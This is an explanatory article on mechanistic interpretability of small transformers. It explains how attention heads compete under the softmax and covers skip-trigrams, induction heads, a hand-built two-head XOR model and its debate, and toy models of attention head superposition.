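# How attention heads in small transformers handle competing patterns

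## How an attention head divides its attention

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At each word of a text, the head collects information from the words so far and adds it to the model's internal record of the current word. It gives some words a larger share of its attention than others, but the shares always add up to 1. When training has stored several patterns in one head, they compete for this fixed total, and a strong pattern can leave a weak one with almost no attention. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have studied this competition mainly in small transformers, where they can follow individual numbers from input to output.

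### What a transformer computes

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. At each position the model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a function called the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7.

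Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per position, which in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers. Each vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token at its position. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a calculation on the vector's own position alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts each vector into logits.

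Because the components' outputs are added together, an analyst can multiply one head's output by the unembedding matrix to see how far that head raised or lowered each logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this technique, called direct logit attribution, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the model, as a constant for the given input.

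### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64. The score is high when the query vector at $i$ and the key vector at $j$ point in similar directions. A softmax over the positions then turns the scores into attention weights:

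$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is a sum over positions, each multiplied by its weight:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which changes nothing of substance because training can absorb it into the weights.

The query and key matrices affect only the attention weights. They form the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a position. To show that one can study the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues propose running the model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and holding them at those values on the second. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the logits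 on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Each token's contribution adds to the others', so any interference between tokens in such a model must come from the softmax.

### Skip-trigrams

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the head works directly on token embeddings, and its two circuits become two very large tables. The QK table gives a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV table gives the change each earlier token makes to each logit per unit of attention. Combined, the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "X ... Y, then Z", in which an earlier token X and the current token Y together change the logit of Z.

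"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that 10 of the 12 heads in its one-layer model were largely copying heads, which raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. This count relies on a summary measure that the paper treats as good but imperfect evidence. Some heads partly specialised in names that the tokeniser splits. "Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". Other patterns were less direct copying, such as "Israel ... K, then nes", which begins to spell Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament, which the tokeniser also splits.

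Splitting the work between two tables limits the patterns a head can represent. A three-way pattern over tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ must take the form $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where the QK circuit supplies $f_1$ and the OV circuit supplies $f_2$. Suppose a head has learned both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely when "keep" is attended to. The OV circuit doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call such unwanted combinations bugs and report seeing them often, though they did not measure how much the bugs reduce accuracy. They suspect the tradeoff benefits the model overall.

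Large entries in the tables are only a partial guide to behaviour, because how much attention a token with a score of 3 receives depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a note, and it later led to a dispute over whether a one-layer model is a set of skip-trigrams.

### How patterns compete

In an invented example, the current token is "K" and three earlier tokens matter: "Israel" with a score of 3, "minister" with 1 and "the" with 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If full attention to "Israel" would raise the logit of "nes" by 4, the head raises it by about 3.4 at a weight of 0.84.

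Suppose the same head also completes split names, and the text contains an earlier " Karl" with a score of 5. Its exponential is 148.4, which raises the sum to 172.2, so " Karl" receives 0.86 of the attention. The attention on "Israel" drops to 0.12 and its push on "nes" to about 0.5, although neither its score nor the head's weights have changed. If " Karl" itself does not change the logit of "nes", the odds of "nes" against any other unaffected token are now about 18 times lower. Blocking occurs when a position with a higher score, called the distractor (here " Karl"), receives attention that another position would have received, so that the other position's pattern has little effect.

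Adding the distractor doesn't change the ratio of the weight on "Israel" to the weight on "minister". The ratio is $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4 to 1, and depends only on those two tokens' scores. A distractor shrinks every other weight by the same factor, which is a useful sign to look for when working out why a pattern failed.

With only two tokens the rule is short. If one token's score is lower than the other's by a gap $g$, its share is

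$$\frac{e^{s-g}}{e^{s}+e^{s-g}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

When the gap in score $g$ is 0, the two tokens split the attention evenly. The weaker token gets 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and under 1% at a gap of 5, so a modest difference in score is enough for the stronger token to block the weaker one almost completely.

A token's share of attention also depends on how many other tokens there are. A token that scores 5 higher than a single competitor gets over 99% of the attention, but if it scores 5 higher than each of 999 others, it gets only about 13%, because their small exponentials add up. It would need a lead of about 10 to get back to 96%. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that when scores stay within a fixed range, individual weights shrink towards the order of 1/L as the sequence length L grows. It derives this for a whole family of normalising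 functions, including softmax. A pattern that has to work in long texts therefore needs a larger lead than one that only has to outscore a single distractor.

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a head cannot turn all its attention down at once, even where none of its patterns applies. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) makes this point in arguing for a more flexible rule. Trained heads often get round the limitation by directing attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, from which they copy very little. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) analyses a modified softmax with an explicit null option. As with the distractor, the null option reduces the total attention that goes to real tokens and preserves the proportions among them.

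All of this happens inside a single head. Two heads in the same layer have separate softmaxes, so each has a full unit of attention to distribute. If one head carried the "Israel" pattern and another carried the split names, " Karl" would take no attention away from "Israel". The heads could still promote different next tokens, but they would do so by adding to the logits.

### The induction circuit

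A head in a second attention layer can use the output of earlier heads as well as the tokens themselves. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models learn to use this ability mainly to form what the researchers named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in the layer below.

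Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the sequence A B C A B as an example in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. To repeat the pattern, the next letter would be C.

In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position attends to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. At position 3, the stream contains the identity of the current token, "C", and, in a different set of directions, that of the previous token, "B".

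In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at position 5 from the current token, B. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The score is therefore high wherever the preceding token was B:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head has added | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing before it | low |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | low |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | high |
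| 4 | A | preceded by C | low |
| 5 | B | preceded by A | low |

If the matching position's score is 5 higher than each of the other four, it gets about 97% of the attention. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, so it raises the logit of C, the token at position 3. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's keys. Without a match, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect.

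This mechanism does not depend on which tokens A, B and C are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless in such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in the code for their diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also use output from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is the minimal version of what the model had learned.

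It is less clear how much induction heads matter in larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more preceding text. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) complicates the hypothesis by separating induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. It finds that the two mechanisms are distinct but correlated.

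The circuit has held up better than the larger claim. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies three induction heads in a trained model and three previous-token heads that feed them. More recent work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, found induction heads throughout the depth of a larger model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched on something looser than the exact token.

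### Three ways to suppress a pattern

Blocking is only one way for a pattern to fail. In the earlier example, "Israel ... K, then nes", the head's push on "nes" could fall from 3.4 to 0.5, or something could cancel most of it.

A distractor may have taken the attention, as " Karl" did above. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) calls the resulting behaviour an "absence rule", in which an output appears only if a certain distractor is not in the context.

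Alternatively, an earlier head may have lowered the attention score. It can change the key at "Israel" or the query at "K" by writing into the residual stream at that token. Either change can reduce the dot product of the query and key. The attention that "Israel" loses then goes to the other tokens, in proportion to the exponentials of their scores.

The head may also have contributed its full output while another component offset it by adding a vector that lowers the logit of "nes". Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in heads that attend mostly to the current token and have OV circuits with large negative eigenvalues, so they tend to write the negative of what they read. They suggested that these heads clear space in the residual stream, but left open whether the heads do so only under certain conditions.

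With the numbers chosen to match, all three leave "nes" with the same net push of about 0.5:

| | Score of "Israel" | Weight of "Israel" | Weight of "minister" | Head's push on "nes" | Push from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | +3.4 | 0 |
| " Karl" takes the attention | 3 | 0.12 | 0.02 | +0.5 | 0 |
| An earlier head lowers the score | −0.7 | 0.12 | 0.65 | +0.5 | 0 |
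| Another component writes against the output | 3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | +3.4 | −2.9 |

The model's prediction alone cannot distinguish these cases. A distractor and a lowered score both leave "Israel" with a weight of 0.12, but they differ in the raw score and in the weight on the bystander "minister". An opposing component shows up only in the logits.

### How researchers test these accounts

Attention weights and logit contributions describe what happened on a given input. To find out what the prediction depends on, researchers intervene.

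Ablation removes a component's output and measures how the prediction changes. Researchers can set the output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its value from another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states that never arise in normal use, which makes the result harder to interpret. They also describe self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that a head was unimportant. Ablating a whole head is also a problem for studying competing patterns, because it removes every pattern in the head at once.

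Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether they contain " Karl", copies a chosen activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. Path patching narrows this to a single connection, such as the effect of a previous-token head on the keys of one induction head. The result depends on the pair of inputs, and designing good pairs takes a lot of work. Proposed circuits also rarely explain a behaviour completely. According to Barez and colleagues, they typically explain 60–80% of its variance.

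Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that individual numbers in a model's activations seldom correspond to anything recognisable. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active and $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. The $\lambda$ term penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly, and call it a feature if those texts have something in common. This makes it possible to state attention patterns over features as well as over single tokens. The dictionaries are far from clean, though. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the entries in a poorly tuned SAE may almost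 never activate, and that a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, which then fails to activate where it should. They also note that attention outputs are the least studied of the places where people train SAEs, behind the residual stream and MLP outputs.

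## A one-layer model in which one token blocks another

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models as skip-trigrams. They wrote that once the query-key and output-value tables are multiplied out, "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". They compared the result to the weights of a giant linear regression, which are too numerous to hold in mind, though it is clear what each one does. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this description leaves out the competition for attention. He designed a small model by hand that uses one token to block another, which lets it solve a task that no collection of skip-trigrams can solve.

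### The four-string task

The task has four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth. After A, the letter C leads to T and D leads to F. After B, C leads to F and D leads to T. This relation is exclusive-or (XOR), because the answer is T when exactly one of the statements "the first letter is A" and "the second letter is D" is true.

No single letter is enough to predict the answer. A occurs in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F, and the same is true of B, C and D. Q comes just before the answer in all four strings.

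Adding up the letters' separate effects doesn't help either. In a collection of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter shifts the logit of T relative to the logit of F by a fixed amount, whatever the other letter is. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $q$ be the shift that comes from Q itself. To get all four strings right, the model needs:

$$a + c + q > 0 \quad \text{(ACQT)}$$
$$a + d + q < 0 \quad \text{(ADQF)}$$
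$$b + c + q < 0 \quad \text{(BCQF)}$$
$$b + d + q > 0 \quad \text{(BDQT)}$$

Adding the conditions for ACQT and BDQT gives $a+b+c+d+2q > 0$, but adding those for ADQF and BCQF gives $a+b+c+d+2q < 0$, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions.

Shlegeris's proof uses logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If the four strings are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that end in T are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two that end in F. When the strings are equally common, such a classifier reaches its lowest training loss by giving T and F a 50% chance each for every string. Knowing the positions doesn't help, because his definition of a skip-trigram already lets the effect depend on the earlier token's position.

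### How two heads solve it

Shlegeris's model has one attention layer with two heads. He used scores of 100,000 and −100,000, which make the blocking complete. Scores of 10 and −10 have nearly the same effect and make the arithmetic easier to read. All the scores below are for attention from Q, the only position where the model has to make a prediction.

| Letter | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
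|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

On the input ACQ, the exponentials of head 1's scores are about 0.00005 for A, 1 for C and 0.00005 for Q. C gets 0.9999 of the attention, so the head raises the logit of T. If the first letter is B instead, its exponential is about 22,026. B then gets 0.99995 of the attention and C gets 0.00005. If full attention to C adds 5 to the logit of T, head 1 adds 5.0 on ACQ and 0.0002 on BCQ, even though C has the same score and output entry in both cases.

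Head 2 has the roles of A and B reversed, so it covers the strings on which head 1 writes nothing:

| Input | Head 1: weight on first letter | Head 1: weight on second letter | Head 1 writes | Head 2: weight on first letter | Head 2: weight on second letter | Head 2 writes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | T | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost nothing | T |
| ADQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | F | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost nothing | F |
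| BCQ | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost nothing | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | F | F |
| BDQ | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost nothing | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | T | T |

Head 1 therefore follows an absence rule, in which C raises T only if B is absent. The blocking can be much less complete than this. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the head that should produce the answer gives the second letter 0.79 of its attention and the head that should be blocked gives it 0.12, so the model still produces the right answer.

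One head would not be enough. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) proves that no single weighted average of the kind softmax produces can represent exclusive-or, although several heads or layers can. The four-string task shows why. Write $e_x$ for the exponential of a letter's score and $v_x$ for how far the letter pushes T above F per unit of attention. On an input with letters $x$, $y$ and Q, a single head contributes

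$$\frac{e_x v_x + e_y v_y + e_Q v_Q}{e_x + e_y + e_Q}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether T or F has the higher logit. But the numerator is a sum with one term per letter, so the four conditions contradict each other as before. (Any constant contribution from Q's own embedding adds the same number to every $v$.) Two heads have different denominators, and the sum of their fractions can't be split into one term per letter. Shlegeris points out that even a single head can compute functions that skip-trigrams cannot. By the argument above, the difference is in the size of the logits, and so in the model's confidence, while its top choice always matches that of some sum with one term per letter.

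A "skip-quadgram", which combines two earlier tokens with the current one, can handle the four strings easily. However, the softmax denominator includes every score in the text, so Shlegeris argues that for patterns of any fixed length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can express some task that those patterns can't.

### What a single weight means

Shlegeris counts a parameter as understandable if one can tell its role without learning about the other parameters or the data. The scores in his model fail that test. In head 1, C's score of 0 gives it nearly all the attention after A and almost none after B. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so one can interpret C's 0 only by comparing it with the other scores in the softmax.

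He also sketched how this might come up in a real language model. Suppose a head attends to nouns in news articles and raises the logits of related nouns. The same words can appear in Python source code, where those predictions would be wrong. The head could avoid them by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing when it does. An analyst who listed the head's skip-trigrams would find the nouns but miss the blocking effect of the keywords, because a keyword that changes no logit isn't part of any skip-trigram worth listing. Shlegeris did not say that any model works this way, but he said he wasn't comfortable ruling out the mechanism without evidence.

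Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, replied that he understood the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to molecular biology, where a protein tends to bind to certain other proteins, and one with a higher binding affinity can block another from binding. Binding affinity is still a valid concept despite this blocking, and Olah thought the same was true of skip-trigrams in one-layer models. In these terms, B has a high affinity for head 1 and C has a middling one. The table of affinities stays correct, as long as readers remember that its entries can have second-order interactions.

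Olah acknowledged that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised, until he saw the example, that the competition could produce this behaviour. He also thought that readers had taken the paper's claim to be stronger than he and his co-authors intended. The phrase "independent skip-trigram models" was meant to convey that the heads are independent of one another, and he planned to add a clarification that linked to Shlegeris's example.

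The two agree on the mathematics. The tables and the softmax together determine every output exactly, so Olah is right that the weights leave nothing out. But the comparison with a linear regression looks too strong. In a regression, one can state what an input does without knowing the other inputs, which isn't possible for C in head 1. Elhage and colleagues had warned, for instance, that a zero weight may only mean that another head performs the same function, and that scores aren't comparable between different current tokens. Neither of those warnings covers two earlier tokens that compete for the same head. "Second-order" is also a slight understatement, because no list of blocking pairs would capture the combined effect of many weak competitors.

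### Explanations for all inputs or for typical ones

More broadly, Shlegeris is sceptical of attempts to understand a model without reference to its inputs, because a model's internals seem to him intricately related to facts about the data. For example, "C ... Q, then T" describes head 1 well on strings that begin with A but is useless on strings that begin with B, so how good the description is overall depends on how often each kind of string occurs.

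Olah agreed that anyone reverse-engineering a program would want to watch it run, and he had often used data in his own work. He also granted that nobody can call a skip-trigram such as "keep ... in bay" a bug without some outside idea of what text the model ought to predict, since nothing in the weights alone marks it as different from any other. But he most wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike its training data, and an explanation tied to a narrow set of inputs may fail on those. In the protein analogy, a list of which proteins block which in practice is shorter and easier to use than a table of affinities, but it may be wrong for an unusual mixture, while the table applies to any mixture.

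The four-string model is a small test of this point. Someone who studied it only on its own four strings might conclude that exactly one head always writes an answer. But on the input ABCQ, which the task never contains, B takes the attention in head 1 and A takes it in head 2, so neither head writes anything and T and F come out equal. One can predict this from the score table but not from that rule of thumb. Olah suggested that one could derive the practical list from the general table, using the affinities and a list of which chemicals occur together to work out which will block which.

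His worry came partly from experience. Early in his time at Anthropic, he looked at how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as input, and quickly found interesting patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, his explanation no longer held. The components he thought he had understood were also doing other things, which were often their main role. He described this as a casual investigation, so it is an example of how such work can go wrong, not evidence of how often it does.

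Shlegeris was sympathetic, but asked whether the account of induction heads had the same weakness. Those heads also do other things, so the account describes their behaviour on text where induction applies. He allowed that such text is far more common than the sentences in a narrow naming task. Olah moderately disagreed. Induction seemed to him to be at least the main function of most induction heads, though he based this on informal inspection of many random examples and accepted that the heads might have weaker secondary behaviours. Shlegeris withdrew some experimental results he had cited, agreeing that they didn't bear on the question.

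Another Redwood researcher asked whether studying a real model on narrow inputs is any better than training a toy model on those inputs and studying that. Olah said he might prefer the toy model. A real model can have overlapping circuits that show up only on text the analyst left out. The toy model avoids this problem because it was trained only on the narrow task, but nobody knows how much it resembles a large model.

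### Whether training finds such solutions

Shlegeris thought ordinary training would probably find his two-head solution without much trouble, but he didn't report trying it. For one-layer language models, he gave only a loose summary of work by participants in an interpretability programme, who found that bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model somewhat, but not excellently.

A task with numbers gives clearer evidence. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models, each with a single head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. The head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in value adds about 1.24 to the score, almost regardless of the current token, so a number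 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. A 45 gets about 480 times as much attention as a 40. The hardest inputs have one copy of the largest number and three of the number just below it. A 45 with three 44s still gets 53% of the attention, but it would get less than half if the ratio were below 3.

Training produced this blocking every time, although the task does not strictly require it. Each number could instead raise its own logit and lower the logits of all smaller numbers. A head that spread its attention evenly would then find the answer by adding these effects, provided it had enough dimensions to store them. The result therefore supports Shlegeris's guess that training readily makes use of competition, but it does not show that training finds the particular arrangement of two heads that exclusive-or needs.

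Gross and colleagues also tested how much accuracy their explanation could guarantee. Running a model on all 17 million possible inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations. A proof that relied on the split into query-key circuit, output-value circuit and direct path needed only about $2^{25}$, and it guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that relied more on the explanation were shorter still but guaranteed about 70% at best, because of small irregularities in the weights. These irregularities hardly affect the model's answers, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to assume the worst case. It is therefore possible to reason from the weights to behaviour on every input with the competition included, as Olah hoped, but even in this tiny model a short description of the mechanism gives a much weaker guarantee.

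*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows that a one-layer, two-head transformer can learn exclusive-or in a single training step. The input is a long row of values, each +1 or −1, and the answer depends on the product of two of them, whose positions the model has to learn. The result has limited relevance to blocking because the attention scores in this model depend only on position, so one value can't block another the way B blocks C. Each head learns to attend to one of the two positions, and a fixed output rule computes the exclusive-or by multiplying the heads' outputs. An ordinary transformer adds its heads' outputs, which is why Shlegeris needed the softmax to compute the exclusive-or. Competition between positions still helps the model find the right ones. In the paper's experiments, softmax attention did better than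 a variant that weights each position separately.

### Choosing the name that was not repeated

The trained model most directly connected to Shlegeris's example comes from *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025). Indirect object identification is a standard test in interpretability research. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name the sentence hasn't repeated. GPT-2 small handles such sentences with a long chain of heads. Adhikari asked how small a circuit could do the task.

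In Adhikari's version, each input consists of a start token, three names and a middle marker. The model then has to give the name that occurs only once. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary. With six names there are 60 possible inputs. The models have no MLPs or layer normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

A single head fails, giving the two names in the input about 50% each. This makes sense because a head's output-value circuit treats a name the same way at every position. If the head copies names, a second mention can only add to the repeated name's logit. Two heads of half the size, with the same total number of parameters, reach 100% accuracy.

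Adhikari decomposed the residual stream at the middle marker to see what each head contributed. One head attends to the first two names and raises both. The other attends to the third name and to the name that occurs once, and its output points mostly in the direction of the correct name minus the repeated one. With round numbers in place of the measured ones, the outputs add up like this:

| | Correct name | Repeated name |
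|---|---|---|
| Adding head | +1 | +1 |
| Contrasting head | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 |

The division is less tidy in the trained model, where the contrasting head also contributes something in the direction of the sum.

Skip-trigrams can solve this task when the template is fixed, although Adhikari describes it as beyond their capacity. Suppose the first and second names each raise their own logits by 1, and the third name lowers its own by 1. The correct name then ends up at 1, while the repeated name and every name that didn't appear end up at 0. These are skip-trigrams in Shlegeris's sense, which allows for position, and they solve all 60 cases by addition. Two heads could implement them without any blocking, one by copying the first two names and the other by writing the negative of the third. One of Adhikari's tests fits this account fairly well. When all the names had the same averaged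 embedding, so that only position could guide attention, one head attended to the first two names and the other mainly to the third.

The contrasting head's attention to the name that occurs once doesn't show that the head has identified that name. In a one-layer model, a name's score depends only on the name and its position, not on whether the name occurs again. For the same first two names, the ratio of attention between them must therefore be the same whichever one is repeated. Attention averaged over many names can still favor the single name. Suppose John has a high score everywhere and Mary a low one. If John is the single name, he gets nearly all the attention. If John occurs twice, his two mentions get about half each and Mary gets little. Averaged over both cases, the single name receives about a half and each mention of the repeated name about a quarter. Competition may therefore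 have shaped Adhikari's heat maps without being how the model solves the task.

Adhikari also cites a large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, of the contrasting head's query-key matrix as a sign of suppression. This is weak evidence because the eigenvalue summarises scores between all pairs of tokens, but only the scores from the middle marker affect the answer.

The fixed template also limits what 100% accuracy means. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so the model couldn't be tested on unseen ones. "Subtract the third name" works only if the repeated name is always third. Adhikari acknowledges that the study didn't vary the length or structure of the sequences, and doesn't know when two heads would stop being enough. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without position information, accuracy was about 70%. A model that treated all names alike would have done worse, because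 it would predict the repeated name if each mention raised a name's own logit, and a name that never appeared if each mention lowered it. The model must therefore have learned something specific to particular names, perhaps with the help of blocking, but the reported attention patterns don't show how.

With a second layer, a score can take repetition into account. Adhikari trained a model with one head in each of two layers. In the first layer, the third name attends more to one or the other of the earlier names, depending on which it repeats. The second head relies on that information. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the values by about 93%, and removing it from the keys by about 27%. Adhikari takes this as a hint that training finds it easier to pass information between layers than to divide the work between two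 heads in one layer.

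## Toy models that spread patterns over several heads

The four-string task needs two heads because one softmax cannot compute exclusive-or. A model can also run short of heads because its patterns are incompatible with each other. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan asked what a one-layer model does when it has to learn more incompatible patterns than it has heads. They thought it might use a form of superposition, in which a layer of neurons holds more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. They called the version with heads attention head superposition.

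### Patterns that share a source token

Given the patterns "A ... B, then D" and "A ... C, then E", a single head that attends fully to A raises D and E together in both cases, as with "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such patterns OV-incoherent because several current tokens attend back to the same earlier token, but the right output depends on the current token. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) would fix this by adding an interaction term to the architecture that takes in three tokens at once.

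An ordinary transformer can avoid the problem by combining heads. Suppose there is a third pattern, "A ... F, then G", but only two heads. In this example, with invented numbers, head 1 adds 20 to D, −20 to E and 15 to G whenever it attends to A. Head 2 adds −20 to D, 20 to E and 15 to G when it attends to A. A head that doesn't attend to A attends to the BOS token instead and adds nothing.

| Current token | Heads that attend to A | D | E | G | Prediction |
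|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | head 1 | +20 | −20 | +15 | D |
| C | head 2 | −20 | +20 | +15 | E |
| F | both | 0 | 0 | +30 | G |

Neither head produces the third pattern on its own. Ablating head 2 leaves the model predicting D after B, but makes it predict D after F too, because head 1 alone gives D a logit of 20 and G only 15. Someone who looked only at head 1 would describe it as a head for D and miss its contribution to G.

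To see whether training produces anything like this, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on random sequences in which chosen OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread them across heads. In the example they show, at least two heads share each skip-trigram. They concluded that researchers should be careful about studying one head in isolation, because a circuit shared by several heads can be misleading when only part of it is visible. Their wiring diagrams were readable for a handful of patterns but soon became too tangled to follow, and they did not know what algorithm the models were using in those cases.

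### A prediction and its cancellation

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. They found that two heads were enough to fit a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss.

Their example has the patterns "0 ... 1, then 4" and "0 ... 2, then 5". Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if a 0 had come earlier, so it raises 4 at a 1 and 5 at a 2. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the negative of what head 0 wrote. Suppose that full attention changes a logit by 10:

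| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ... 1 | +10 on 4 | the 0 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 0 ... 2 | +10 on 5 | the 0 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| no 0 ... 1 | +10 on 4 | the 1 | −10 on 4 | 0 |
| no 0 ... 2 | +10 on 5 | the 2 | −10 on 5 | 0 |

The condition depends on blocking inside head 1. If the 0 scores 5 higher than the current token, the cancellation shrinks from −10 to about −0.07. Head 1 therefore follows an absence rule: it cancels the prediction only if no 0 is present. The 0 lets the prediction through by acting as a distractor in head 1, without ever raising the logit of 4 or 5 itself.

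The number of patterns can grow without any new heads, because head 0 holds a whole lookup table from current tokens to outputs and head 1 holds the same table with the signs reversed. Head width limits how many patterns fit, since a table with many distinct outputs needs more dimensions than a table with two. In the invented example above, the third pattern needed both heads because each could write only one fixed vector. Head 0 isn't always necessary. It attends only to the current token, and in a model with trained embeddings the direct path from embedding to unembedding can supply the same lookup table, so a single head could do the cancelling.

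Trained models didn't divide the work this neatly. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah report that each of the two heads took a subset of the skip-trigrams. They also write that, once they understood the algorithm, they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for it, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. The task had seemed too large for two heads because they had counted skip-trigrams, but it fits when counted as one prediction and one cancellation.

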